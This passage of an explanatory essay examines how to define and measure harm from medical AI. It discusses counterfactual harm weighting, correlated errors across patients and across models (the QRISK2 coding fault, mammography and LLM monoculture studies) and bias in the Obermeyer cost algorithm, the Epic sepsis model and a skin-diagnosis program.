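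This count requires both readers to see the same cases. MASAI randomly assigned women to one procedure or the other and compared average results, so it did not produce such a count. ScreenTrustCAD could have produced one, because radiologists and a program read the same mammograms. Penda's reviewers could also compare harmful and helpful recommendations, because they had each clinician's notes from before and after the advice.

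Even after a patient's outcome is known, nobody can observe what would have happened under a different treatment, as Dawid and Senn stress in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (2023). Nobody can try two treatments in turn for the same heart attack. This is possible with a stable condition such as recurrent migraine, but the comparison then depends on the assumption that neither the first drug nor the passage of time has changed anything.

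Even in diagnosis, the count is of errors, not patients who end up worse off. How many of the 60 patients lost years of life depends on what earlier treatment would have done for them.

### Whether harm done should count for more than benefit missed

The case for caring about individual harm is clearest when two treatments have the same average result. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, imagine a disease that kills half of untreated patients. The first treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom survive anyway, so 80% survive. The second cures 80% and kills 20%. The first harms nobody, but the second harms 10% of patients in the counterfactual sense, because half of those it kills would have survived without it. Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically favour the first treatment, while a system trained only to maximise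 survival would rate the two equally.

An interventionist can reply that the example gives the reader information a trial would not. A trial would show that both treatments cut deaths from 50% to 20%, and for each treatment the share of patients harmed could be anywhere from 0 to 20%. Doctors sometimes have other evidence, since a death from liver poisoning looks different from a death from the disease. But a post-mortem that identifies the drug as the cause of death does not show whether the patient would have survived without it.

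Richens and colleagues propose that a system should subtract a penalty for expected harm from the average benefit. They measure harm by how much worse off the patient is than under a default action, such as giving no treatment. They tried this on a statistical model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, built from trial data. The dose with the greatest average effect on symptoms was 19.3 mg a day. With a very heavy penalty, where the system accepts extra harm only for 101 times as much extra benefit, the best dose was 17.3 mg. Lowering the dose enough to remove 90% of the expected harm reduced the average effect by only 2%.

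That looks like an excellent trade-off, and it suggests that the last few milligrams do little for the average patient. But "harm" in this calculation means only worse symptoms than the patient would have had without the drug. It excludes side effects, a more familiar reason for keeping a dose low. The estimated size of the harm also depends on the model's assumptions about how the same patient would respond to different doses, which average trial results cannot confirm.

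Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang (2022), in *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities*, connect the extra weight with the old medical maxim "first, do no harm". On their reading, it is worse to kill a patient who would have lived without treatment than to withhold treatment from one whom it would have saved. Suppose that harming one patient counts as much as saving w patients. The value of switching in the worked example, measured in patients saved, is then

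S − wH = 2,000 − (w − 1)H.

If harm and benefit count equally (w = 1), the unknown H drops out and switching is worth 2,000. If harm counts double (w = 2), switching is worth 2,000 − H, which could range from a gain of 2,000 to a loss of 6,000, so the trial result is not enough to decide whether to switch. The system is at least as good as the clinicians for every possible value of H only if w is 1.25 or less.

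A decision-maker who wants to use a larger weight therefore needs another rule for dealing with ignorance, such as assuming the worst. Ben-Michael and colleagues instead look for the policy that minimises the greatest possible loss relative to a comparison policy. They applied this to right heart catheterisation, a test in which doctors thread a tube into the heart, and found that the recommendations varied substantially with the weight and the comparison policy.

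Sarvet and Stensrud question the weighting. Withholding a treatment from someone it would kill and giving it to someone it would save both save a life, and it isn't obvious why one should count for more. They also doubt that "first, do no harm" requires this weighting. In medical ethics, risky decisions are commonly judged by whether the doctor took due care. A doctor who chooses one of two treatments with equal average results has taken due care, even though some patients would have done better on the other.

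Sarvet and Stensrud add that, in general, more people will die if policymakers give harm extra weight. In the worked example, a regulator who rejects the system accepts 2,000 additional bad outcomes per 100,000 patients. Defenders of the weighting can answer that a death the doctor causes is worse than one the doctor fails to prevent. Sarvet and Stensrud respond that nobody can ever check which kind of death occurred, so nobody can observe whether such a policy achieved its purpose.

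Choosing between a clinician and a system raises a further difficulty, because it is unclear which option counts as "doing" something and which is the default. Suppose H is 5,000 and S is 7,000, and harm counts double. Replacing clinicians with the system would save 7,000 patients and harm 5,000, which count as 10,000, so the clinicians should stay. But if the hospital already uses the system, going back to clinicians would save 5,000 and harm 7,000, which count as 14,000, so the system should stay. The rule therefore favours whichever option is already in place. This is defensible when the existing option is no treatment and the body may heal itself, but much less so when both options are ways of choosing a drug.

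Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024), in *Russian roulette*, show that weighing harm more heavily than benefit can lead to advice nobody would accept. A player must use one of two guns, which kill with probability 1/6 and 1/7. If the outcomes with the two guns are independent, then out of every 42 players, on average, 30 would survive with either gun, one would die with either, six would die only with the more dangerous gun, and five only with the safer one. Switching all the players from the more dangerous gun to the safer one would therefore save six and kill five. If harm counts double, the five deaths outweigh the six lives saved, and players should keep the more dangerous gun.

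Gelman and Mikhaeil then apply the same numbers to two snakebite antidotes. The existing one fails in the one-sixth of patients who have a certain genetic condition, and the new one fails in the one-seventh who have a different condition. Switching raised everyone's chance of survival in the roulette example, but here it would kill particular people whom the existing antidote would reliably have cured, so they think a preference for the existing treatment could make sense. They suggest comparing each person's chance of survival under the two options and giving extra weight only where switching lowers that chance.

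Failures of medical AI can depend on fixed facts about the patient or on chance. A scan reader that always misses one type of tumour fails because of the kind of tumour the patient has. Chance determines who is harmed by a dosing system if its patients all face the same risk. The average results of a trial would look the same in both cases, so the distinction is hard to use without some knowledge of why the system fails.

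Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026) defend the weighting in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*. They show that there are many ways to turn it into a rule about chances, one of which again recommends the more dangerous gun. In their view, the weight expresses the decision-maker's values, and a weight that is absurd in one setting can be reasonable in another. Their example is a judge who accepts slightly more reoffending to avoid coercing people who would not have reoffended. This is a fair defence of the weighting's coherence, but it gives a hospital no reason to adopt it.

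### Three treatments in a circle

With more than two options, trying to minimise the number of people harmed can lead round in a circle. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument*, demonstrate this with three invented ways of managing latent tuberculosis, a dormant infection that can become active. The table lists the possible results from best to worst, with the share of patients who have each:

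| | No treatment | Strong antibiotics | Weak antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6. Cured without side effects | | | 1/6 |
| 5. Cured with side effects | | 1/2 | |
| 4. Still latent | 5/6 | | |
| 3. Resistant to weak antibiotics | | | 5/6 |
| 2. Resistant to strong antibiotics | | 1/2 | |
| 1. Dead within a year | 1/6 | | |

Strong antibiotics cure half of patients, who are better off than they would have been without treatment, since untreated patients either die or stay infected. The other half are better off only if they would have died untreated, which is true of at most one sixth of all patients. Compared with no treatment, strong antibiotics therefore benefit between half and two thirds of patients and harm the rest, so they help at least as many as they harm.

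Weak antibiotics are better than strong ones by the same margin. They are better for the half of patients who would have developed resistance to strong antibiotics, and perhaps for up to another sixth who would avoid side effects. So a doctor who wants to help at least as many patients as she harms can move from no treatment to strong antibiotics, and then from strong to weak. Yet weak antibiotics leave between two thirds and five sixths of patients worse off than no treatment would have, because five sixths end up with a resistant infection, which is an improvement only for those who would have died without treatment.

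Something similar could happen with software updates. Suppose a hospital replaces version 1 of a program with version 2 because more patients do better with version 2 than do worse, and later replaces version 2 with version 3 for the same reason. Most patients could still do worse with version 3 than they would have with version 1.

The circle arises because the doctor counts people and ignores how much each gains or loses, so avoiding side effects counts for as much as avoiding death. An interventionist gives each result a score and compares averages, which always produces a consistent ranking. But the ranking depends on the scores. If the six results score 1 to 6, all three options average 3.5. Sawant and Stensrud show that with scores of 0, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 10, from worst to best, strong antibiotics come first and no treatment last. With 0, 1, 5, 8, 9 and 10, no treatment comes first and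 strong antibiotics last. Both sets of scores follow the agreed order of the results, so somebody still has to decide how bad a resistant infection is compared with a latent one.

Not every counterfactual rule leads to a circle. Richens and colleagues take account of the size of each harm and compare every option with the same default, so each option gets a single number and the options can be ranked without a circle. Koch and colleagues reply more generally that Sawant and Stensrud treat one choice among three options as three separate choices between two. If the doctor scores each option by considering what all three would have done for the patient, the ranking is consistent. But her preference between two drugs can then depend on whether a third is available, which many people will find nearly as odd as a circle.

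### Approving a system that is better on average

A regulator deciding whether a system may replace clinicians often faces a simpler problem, with two options and outcomes that are either good or bad. In such cases, both definitions lead to the same decision if harm and benefit count equally, as Sawant and Stensrud acknowledge. The regulator should then approve the system in the worked example, because it saves 2,000 more patients than it harms at every point in the range.

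The interventionist definition requires more than a better overall average. If patients with kidney disease do worse under the system, it is harmful to them, and the hospital should leave their treatment to clinicians. Bad outcomes would then fall to 7,700 per 100,000 instead of 8,000. A developer who reports only the overall figure has not shown that the system is harmless even in this sense, although it is hard to estimate the difference reliably for each kind of patient.

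Under the counterfactual definition with extra weight for harm, the same trial might not be enough, because the developer would also have to show that H is small, for instance by showing that the system rarely changes the treatment. Scauda, Freidling and Zhao (2026), in *Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions*, propose a compromise that maximizes average benefit while keeping worst-case harm below a fixed limit. They rank groups of patients by average benefit per unit of worst-case harm and switch the highest-ranked groups first.

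Switching the 5,000 very ill patients prevents 500 bad outcomes and harms at most 500 people. Switching the other 95,000 prevents 1,500 and harms at most 4,000. If the hospital limited the number of people who could be harmed to 2,500, it would switch all of the very ill patients and half of the others, preventing 1,250 bad outcomes instead of 2,000. The limit would therefore certainly result in 750 more bad outcomes, to protect against a harm that may not exist.

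Average outcomes among patients with the same known features are the better basis for approval, because a rejection might protect no one, and no one could identify the patients it did protect, before or after the decision. Regulators who still want to give harm extra weight should at least state the weight and the default they are using, since either can change the decision.

The number harmed, H, still matters after approval, because it is the number of further bad outcomes a hospital could prevent if it knew which patients to leave to clinicians. If H is zero, everyone who does badly under the system would also have done badly under clinicians, so the hospital can do no better than to use the system for everyone. If H is 8,000, leaving those 8,000 patients to clinicians would prevent every remaining bad outcome.

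## When one error repeats in many patients

A figure such as 8,000 bad outcomes per 100,000 patients is an average, and it doesn't show how much the number varies from year to year. If every bad outcome has its own cause, the number will be nearly the same each year. If many of them share a cause, such as a faulty software update, the same average can come from many good years and a few terrible ones.

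### What correlation does to the number of errors

Suppose a system makes an error in each of N patients with probability p, and let r be the correlation between errors in any two patients. If r is 0, an error in one patient is no guide to whether the system will err in another. If r is 1, the system errs in all of them or in none. The expected number of errors is Np whatever the correlation. The variance, which measures how far the number tends to stray from Np, is

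Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r].

The part before the brackets is the variance when errors are independent. The brackets account for the correlation. Each patient forms a pair with N − 1 others, and every pair adds to the variance, so even a tiny correlation has a large effect when N is large. The table uses N = 100,000 and p = 1%. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance.

| Correlation (r) | Expected errors | Standard deviation |
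|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 31 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 316 |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 995 |

If errors are independent, their number will fall between about 940 and 1,060 in 19 years out of 20. A correlation of 0.01 between errors makes the standard deviation almost as large as the expected number. The effect on any two patients is small, since an error in one raises the chance of an error in the other only from 1% to about 2%.

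Very different patterns of error could produce that figure of 995. A fault might occur one year in ten, causing about 4,000 errors that year and 670 in each of the others, or one year in a hundred, with 10,900 errors that year and 900 in each of the others. The average is about 1,000 in both cases. In the second case, a trial would probably take place in an ordinary year, measure an error rate of 0.9%, and miss the fault.

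A repeated error produces such swings only when its cause is present at some times and absent at others. If a scan reader has always missed one type of tumour, and about the same number of patients have that tumour each year, the misses are already part of the average and the total stays steady.

Doctors' errors have shared causes too, but many of these causes affect only one doctor's patients. Suppose 100 doctors see 1,000 patients each, and errors have a correlation of 0.01 among patients of the same doctor but none between doctors. The standard deviation of the total number of errors is then 104 instead of 995. But doctors also share textbooks, guidelines and habits, so the true figure would be higher than 104.

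A yearly total that varies around an average of 1,000 errors can do more harm than a steady 1,000, even though the expected number of errors is the same, because hospitals have limited capacity. A hospital that can call back and treat 1,000 wrongly reassured patients a year may be unable to do so for 10,900, and each error would then do more harm.

### QRISK2: a coding fault in 2,600 practices

QRISK2 is a formula that estimates a patient's chance of having a heart attack or stroke within ten years. ClinRisk developed it from data on patients in general practice, and the software company TPP built it into SystmOne, a records system that many English GPs use. In 2016 it emerged that TPP's version had been giving some patients wrong scores since 2009.

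According to Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016), the errors came from the handling of the codes that stand for diagnoses and other entries in a medical record. QRISK2 used one set of codes and SystmOne another, so the software had to translate between them. Some codes were missing from the tool, and TPP also made mistakes matching the two sets. If the translation left out a patient's code for a condition that raises the risk of a heart attack, the calculator would treat the patient as not having the condition, and the score would be too low. Other mistakes made scores too high.

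*In full*, a letter by Geddes from NHS England to GP practices, explains that the fault affected only scores the calculator worked out using information from the patient's record. Doctors who cleared the form and typed in the details themselves got the right score, as did anyone who used QRISK2 online. The fault therefore lay in the software integration, not in a learned model, so the case is not evidence of how often machine-learning systems err. It does show how far an error can spread when thousands of practices rely on one piece of software. A learned system that takes its data from patients' records could have the same fault.

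TPP estimated that 260,000 to 270,000 patients were affected, or about 100 in each of 2,600 practices. Over seven years, that is around 14 patients a year in each practice, most with scores that were only slightly wrong.

A slightly wrong score matters most near a threshold for treatment. National guidance recommended offering statins, which lower cholesterol, to people with a risk above 20% until 2014, and above 10% since then. A patient with a true risk of 11% and a score of 9% might miss out on a useful drug, while one with a true risk of 9% and a score of 11% might take it for years without needing to. NHS England asked practices to prioritise patients not on statins whose corrected score now passed a threshold, patients on statins whose corrected score was below 10%, and untreated patients with high blood pressure whose corrected score was now 20% or more.

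Even this review could not always establish who had received the wrong treatment. The corrected scores used current information, and patients had grown older and sometimes sicker since their first score. Statins also lower cholesterol, which lowers the score, so a patient who now scored 8% might have needed the drug all along. In a letter, Geddes advises GPs to tell such patients that nobody knows what their score would have been without treatment, and to let them choose between staying on the drug and stopping it for a trial period.

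The regulator, MHRA (2016), judged the overall risk to the affected patients to be low. TPP expected that the error had pushed only a "handful" of patients across a treatment threshold, although this was an early estimate from the company responsible. A low risk to each patient can still add up to noticeable harm. Suppose the fault kept 1% of the 270,000 patients off statins, and the drugs would have prevented a heart attack or stroke in one in fifty of them. Then 54 people would have had a preventable heart attack or stroke, though the risk to any one of the 270,000 was only one in 5,000.

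### What a second opinion is worth

The usual protection against one reader's mistakes is a second reader. If two readers each miss 10% of cancers, and their misses are independent, together they miss only 1%. Two copies of the same system miss the same 10%, so the second catches none of the cancers the first missed. More generally, if each reader misses a share p of cancers and their misses have correlation r, both miss a share p² + rp(1 − p). With p at 10% and r at 0.5, that is 5.5%.

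Doctors and software fall somewhere in between. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors*, ran a commercial AI program on old mammograms of 454 women in Seoul who had recovered from cancer in one breast and then developed it in the other. They compared its results with what radiologists had reported at the time:

| | AI found | AI missed | Total |
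|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists found | 205 | 38 | 243 |
| Radiologists missed | 66 | 145 | 211 |
| Total | 271 | 183 | 454 |

If their misses had been independent, the program and the radiologists would both have missed about 85 cancers (19%). They both missed 145 (32%), which implies a correlation of about 0.54 between their misses. The program still provided a substantial benefit by finding 66 of the 211 cancers that the radiologists had missed, but an equally accurate reader whose misses were independent of theirs would have found about 126.

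The overlap may come from the images rather than from any similarity between how the program and a radiologist reason. Four fifths of the women had dense breasts, which make tumours hard to see on a mammogram, and doctors found the missed cancers by other means, such as ultrasound and MRI. Some of these cancers were probably invisible to anyone reading the mammogram, and for those a different kind of scan would help more than a third reader.

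There is also evidence that people and programs have different weaknesses. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* (2025) examined 26 breast cancers that either AI or human readers, but not both, had found. The cancers that the AI missed had a median size of 9 mm, compared with 21 mm for those that human readers missed. Because the researchers picked cases of disagreement, the study can't show how common disagreement is. With language models, there is a further reason to expect people and programs to share weaknesses. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) points out that a model trained largely on medical text written by people may absorb the habits of thought that mislead clinicians.

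### Whether different AI models fail on the same cases

Consulting a second company's model may not give a hospital an independent opinion. Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, gave seven AI systems, including versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, 32 real cases, mostly orthopaedic and nearly all with a scan. An expert had chosen each case because it contained something likely to mislead a model. All seven systems failed the same 11 cases. If each system had failed just as often but independently of the others, all seven would have failed the same case about six times. On 9 of the 11 multiple-choice cases, most of the systems picked the same wrong answer.

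The test was small and deliberately difficult, it included no doctors for comparison, and its makers may sell evaluations based on it. However, a larger test supports the same conclusion. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) put 200 written radiology questions to 34 models that hospitals can run on their own computers. They also grouped models into panels of three that decided by majority vote. On average, all three members of a panel chose the same wrong answer to 5.9% of questions. If errors were independent, three models with the average error rate of the 34 would all be wrong on under 2% of questions, and would choose the same wrong answer even less often. In a panel of models from three different developers, the majority was wrong on 13.5% of questions, and a third of those wrong answers were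 unanimous.

Results for images vary more. In *Different Models, Shared Failures*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied programs that outline organs and tumours, and counted roughly the worst third of results as failures. They convert correlation into an effective number of independent models, M/[1 + (M − 1)r], where M is the actual number of models and r is the average correlation between their failures. The denominator is also the factor by which correlation inflates the variance of the number of errors. Four different models were equivalent to between 1.56 and 2.92 independent ones, depending on the task. Models built on the same pretrained component had the most similar results, so products with different names may offer little diversity if they share such a component.

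Progress in AI may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more correlated between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. If a hospital uses one model to check another and upgrades both, each may make fewer errors, but the second may catch a smaller share of the first's errors.

Not all of the evidence agrees. *LiveMedBench* (2026) compared the 100 cases on which each of several models scored worst, and found little overlap between the lists. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, show that apparent correlation depends heavily on the baseline, since even unrelated models will fail together on hard questions. When they allowed for difficulty in a large set of general test results, much of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it reversed. But this correction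 can also hide errors that come from shared training. If researchers test only similar models, a question that all of them get wrong for that reason will look hard, because there is no different model to answer it correctly.

Two models can fail on the same case because it is hard or because they were trained alike. The effect on the patient is the same, but the cause matters to the hospital because a model with different training can help only if similar training caused the failure.

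Agreement between models is still useful evidence that an answer is correct, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. In *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability* (2026), which tested 34 models on 169 radiology questions, the majority typically included 88% of the models when it was correct and 56% when it was wrong. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) compared eight AI answers to each question in three sets of medical questions. All eight agreed on more than half of the questions, but between 13% and 22% of those unanimous answers were wrong. Instructing the AI to play devil's advocate overturned none of 746 unanimous answers. Supplying published evidence against the answer overturned 14% to 27% of the wrong answers and 3% to 6% of the correct ones.

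Developers can sometimes keep models from all making the same mistakes, even with only one set of training data. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) distinguishes two sources of error. Some mistakes depend on random choices made during training, and training several models with different random choices makes it less likely that all of them will make the same mistake. Other mistakes come from gaps in the data. Every model trained on that data will probably share them, and only more data will help. If one scan in 10,000 shows a certain rare tumour, a collection of 10,000 scans has a 37% chance of containing no example, and a collection of 30,000 has a 5% chance.

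### Whether everyone can be worse off with a better algorithm

A monoculture exists when many decision-makers rely on the same system or on near-copies of it. The term comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a region's harvest if everyone plants the same crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that a monoculture can do damage even without a comparable disaster, and even when the shared algorithm is more accurate than what it replaces.

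In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the best remaining candidate according to its own ranking. A firm can get this ranking from a human evaluator, whose errors are independent of the other firm's, or from an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. Under certain conditions, there is always some algorithm more accurate than the evaluators that both firms will adopt, even though the two people they hire would be better on average if both firms had used human evaluators.

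The reason is that when both firms use the algorithm, the one that chooses second has to take the algorithm's second choice. If it used its own evaluator instead, it would often get that evaluator's first choice, who may be someone the algorithm underrated. Suppose the algorithm is just accurate enough to offset this disadvantage, so that a firm whose rival uses it does equally well with either ranking. Adopting it gains that firm nothing but hurts the rival, because a firm that chooses more accurately leaves worse candidates for the other. If the algorithm is very slightly more accurate than this, each firm has a reason to adopt it, but together they lose more than they gain.

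The proof assumes that an evaluator's first choice is better on average than its second, even when an independent evaluator has a different first choice. It also assumes that a firm choosing second does better when its rival is less accurate. Only some standard models of ranking errors satisfy both assumptions, and in the widely used Plackett–Luce model, sharing an algorithm makes no difference. The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples are modest. In one, the hires are worth about 4% less than with human evaluators. In another, with three firms, the average hire is worth 0.551 instead of 0.552.

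The theorem does not apply to ordinary diagnosis, because hospitals do not compete for diagnoses. When one hospital correctly diagnoses a patient's pneumonia, it does not become harder for another hospital to diagnose its own patients. When each patient gets a single opinion, a more accurate system therefore reduces the expected number of errors, no matter how many hospitals use it.

Something similar can happen when patients get two opinions, though. Suppose doctors miss 10% of cancers independently of one another, an algorithm misses 5% independently of the doctors, and a cancer counts as found if either opinion finds it. Two doctors both miss 1%, a doctor and the algorithm both miss 0.5%, and the algorithm consulted twice misses 5%. A clinic that looks only at its own error rate will adopt the algorithm, but if every clinic does so, patients who get a second opinion are five times as likely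 to have their cancer missed. Fewer cancers are still missed overall unless more than about 56% of patients get a second opinion. In a screening programme where two radiologists read every mammogram, replacing one of them with the algorithm would reduce the number of missed cancers, but replacing both would increase it.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that monoculture is less harmful than its critics suppose. Raghavan also co-authored the 2021 theorem. They first address the common worry that a shared algorithm will shut the same people out everywhere. If 90 firms have one job each and there are 100 applicants, ten people will end up without a job whether the firms use one algorithm or ninety, though a shared algorithm may change which ten.

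This reply assumes a fixed number of jobs, as Hedden and Raghavan recognise. They contrast hiring with film awards, where every jury can honour the same actor, so a shared ranking would leave more actors with nothing. They leave medicine to future work, but diagnosis is clearly more like the awards. If a shared system overlooks an unusual heart attack at one hospital and again at the next, nobody else gets a diagnosis in that patient's place. This lack of scarcity makes the 2021 theorem irrelevant to most diagnosis, but it also removes the best defence against the worry about exclusion.

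Hedden and Raghavan's other arguments apply better to medicine. Human decision-makers also make correlated errors, so a shared system should be compared with doctors whose errors are partly correlated. A single system can also combine many different systems. In their hiring simulations, an algorithm that averaged every firm's separate estimates chose better candidates than the firms did separately, and both did better than an ordinary shared algorithm. Averaging would help less with medical models, because they tend to fail on the same cases.

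Hedden and Raghavan find the most persuasive objection to monoculture to be that it can stop people from learning. Suppose two drugs are available and the better one happens to do badly in its first few patients. If every hospital follows one system that always recommends the drug with the better record so far, doctors will never prescribe the better drug again or discover the mistake. If several systems learn from separate patients, at least one is likely to keep recommending it. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, over a long enough period, separate systems are more likely to produce the evidence that identifies the better option. This is a real concern for choosing treatments, but randomised trials can remedy it by assigning some patients to each drug regardless of the record so far.

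Defenders of monoculture can also reply that one correction reaches every user at once. Hedden and Raghavan add that a single algorithm may make faults easier to detect, because outcomes depend directly on it rather than on the interaction of many algorithms. The QRISK2 case supports the first claim better than the second. TPP identified the fault in April 2016 and had repaired the calculator for all its practices by 9 June, far faster than 2,600 practices could have repaired separate calculators. But the fault had gone unnoticed for about seven years, and GPs still had to review the affected patients one by one after the software was repaired.

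## When the errors fall on particular groups or hospitals

A repeated error usually affects patients who have something in common, such as a type of tumour or a code missing from their records. These patients may belong to one group or attend the same hospitals, like the patients scanned on the older machines in the earlier example.

Suppose 90% of patients belong to group A and 10% to group B. Clinicians err in 10% of cases in both groups, while a system errs in 6% of cases in group A and 20% in group B. Per 100,000 patients:

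| | Patients | Clinicians' errors | System's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 90,000 | 9,000 | 5,400 |
| Group B | 10,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| All | 100,000 | 10,000 | 7,400 |

The system makes 26% fewer errors overall but twice as many in group B. Switching to it therefore harms group B in the interventionist sense.

The bottom row also depends on the mix of patients. The system makes fewer errors than clinicians only if group B makes up less than about 29% of patients. At a hospital where half the patients belong to group B, the error rate would rise from 10% to 13%, even though the system's error rate within each group is unchanged.

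A system's errors can fall on particular groups or hospitals because its developers trained it to predict the wrong thing, because a hospital uses it in a different setting from the one it was developed for, or because the training data contained too few cases from one group.

### A wrong target

Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are limited, so the health systems use commercial algorithms to rank patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used of these algorithms, drawing on the records of 43,539 white and 6,079 Black patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically selected patients with scores in the top 3% for its programme and asked doctors to consider the rest of the top 45%.

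The programme was for patients who would need the most care. Need is hard to measure, so the developers trained the algorithm to predict how much each patient's care would cost in the following year. Its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. Among patients scoring in the top 5%, that year's care cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients.

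But care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. All of them had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other reasons, including difficulty getting to a doctor or taking time off work, lower trust in medicine, and doctors treating Black patients differently. Patients who had received less care for the same illnesses got lower scores. At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8.

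Leaving race out of the algorithm's inputs did not prevent the harm. More data would not have helped either, because the algorithm would only have become better at predicting costs.

To measure the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. No real algorithm could achieve this, because the simulation used the illnesses that patients turned out to have. The algorithms the researchers trained themselves better show what is possible. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% selected by an algorithm trained to predict costs, compared with 26.7% for one trained to predict chronic illnesses.

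Doctors corrected very little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that 18.3%, and choosing those predicted to be sickest at each score would have made it 26.9%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. When it worked with the researchers to train the algorithm on a mixture of health and cost, the excess illness among Black patients with the same score as white patients fell by 84%. The study did not examine whom doctors would have chosen without an algorithm, so it shows that Black patients did worse than they would have under a better target, but not that they did worse than before the algorithm existed.

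### A change of setting

In 2018 Epic Systems, a large American supplier of medical records software, released a model that scores hospital patients every 15 minutes for their risk of sepsis. Researchers often summarise such a model by its AUC, the chance that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to one without it. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its model.

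In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of the hospitalisations, and the model missed 1,709 of these cases (67%). It still raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations, almost a fifth of the total, but only about 12% of those involved sepsis. Clinicians had already treated most of the flagged sepsis patients promptly, so the model identified only 183 who had not received timely antibiotics, or one for every 38 hospitalisations with an alert.

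The model's failure looks more like another case of a wrong target than a result of moving to a new hospital. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when clinicians intervened. The model had therefore learned to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at about the time they recognised it.

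A study of the same model in nine hospitals within one network gives better evidence on the effect of setting. University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several illnesses, perhaps because sepsis is harder to distinguish from a very sick patient's other problems. Even departments of the same hospital can differ. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* (2026) found that 95% of the clinical measurements it examined were associated with sepsis in the emergency department, but only 38% in intensive care. Machine-learning models handled these differences better than traditional scores with fixed rules.

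Epic released a second version in 2022, with a different design and the option of retraining it on a hospital's own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it in 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, all of which had retrained it. To compare them, the researchers set each system's threshold so that the model detected 60% of sepsis cases:

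| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold needed (out of 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Patients without sepsis who were flagged | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one at every site. In the cases it detected, it typically warned clinicians 1.4 to 7.1 hours before they first ordered antibiotics or a relevant test. But even after retraining, it flagged patients without sepsis about four times as often in Michigan as at MetroHealth, a hospital in Cleveland. A threshold that works at Emory, in Atlanta, would also miss far more cases in Michigan. The model did worst at the two specialist centres, where patients tend to be sicker and more of them develop sepsis after admission.

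The 60% figure is also too high. The model is unreliable during a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour and had no blood count. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases in Michigan, so the model could have detected only about 42% of all cases there.

By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version, but more than 100 health care organisations still used the first. The study did not measure whether either version saves lives.

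### Thin data

Training reduces a system's average error, so a group that supplies few examples has little influence on the result. *The selective deployment of AI in healthcare* (Vandersluis and Savulescu, 2024) describes a Google program for diagnosing 26 skin conditions. Of the 16,530 samples used to train it, 46 came from people with the darkest of the six standard skin types. If the program had misdiagnosed all 46, its overall error rate would have risen by less than 0.3 percentage points.

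A shortage of data on a group also makes such errors hard to detect. Only one of the 4,146 samples used to test the program came from the darkest skin type, so the measured error rate for that group could only have been 0% or 100%. Google said it gathered more data before the 2021 European release of an app based on the program. But Vandersluis and Savulescu found no public results from real use, and could not tell whether the app had helped or harmed dark-skinned patients.

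Recent tests of Epic's second sepsis model are more reassuring about race. Wong, Currey and colleagues found no sign that it worked disproportionately badly for any racial group. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested a locally trained copy at nine Mass General Brigham hospitals and found an AUC of 0.92 for Black patients and 0.88 for white patients. Results for the smallest groups remain uncertain. The category that combined multiracial, Native American and Pacific Islander patients had only 36 cases of sepsis, and the model's AUC for that category could plausibly be anywhere from 0.85 to 0.94.

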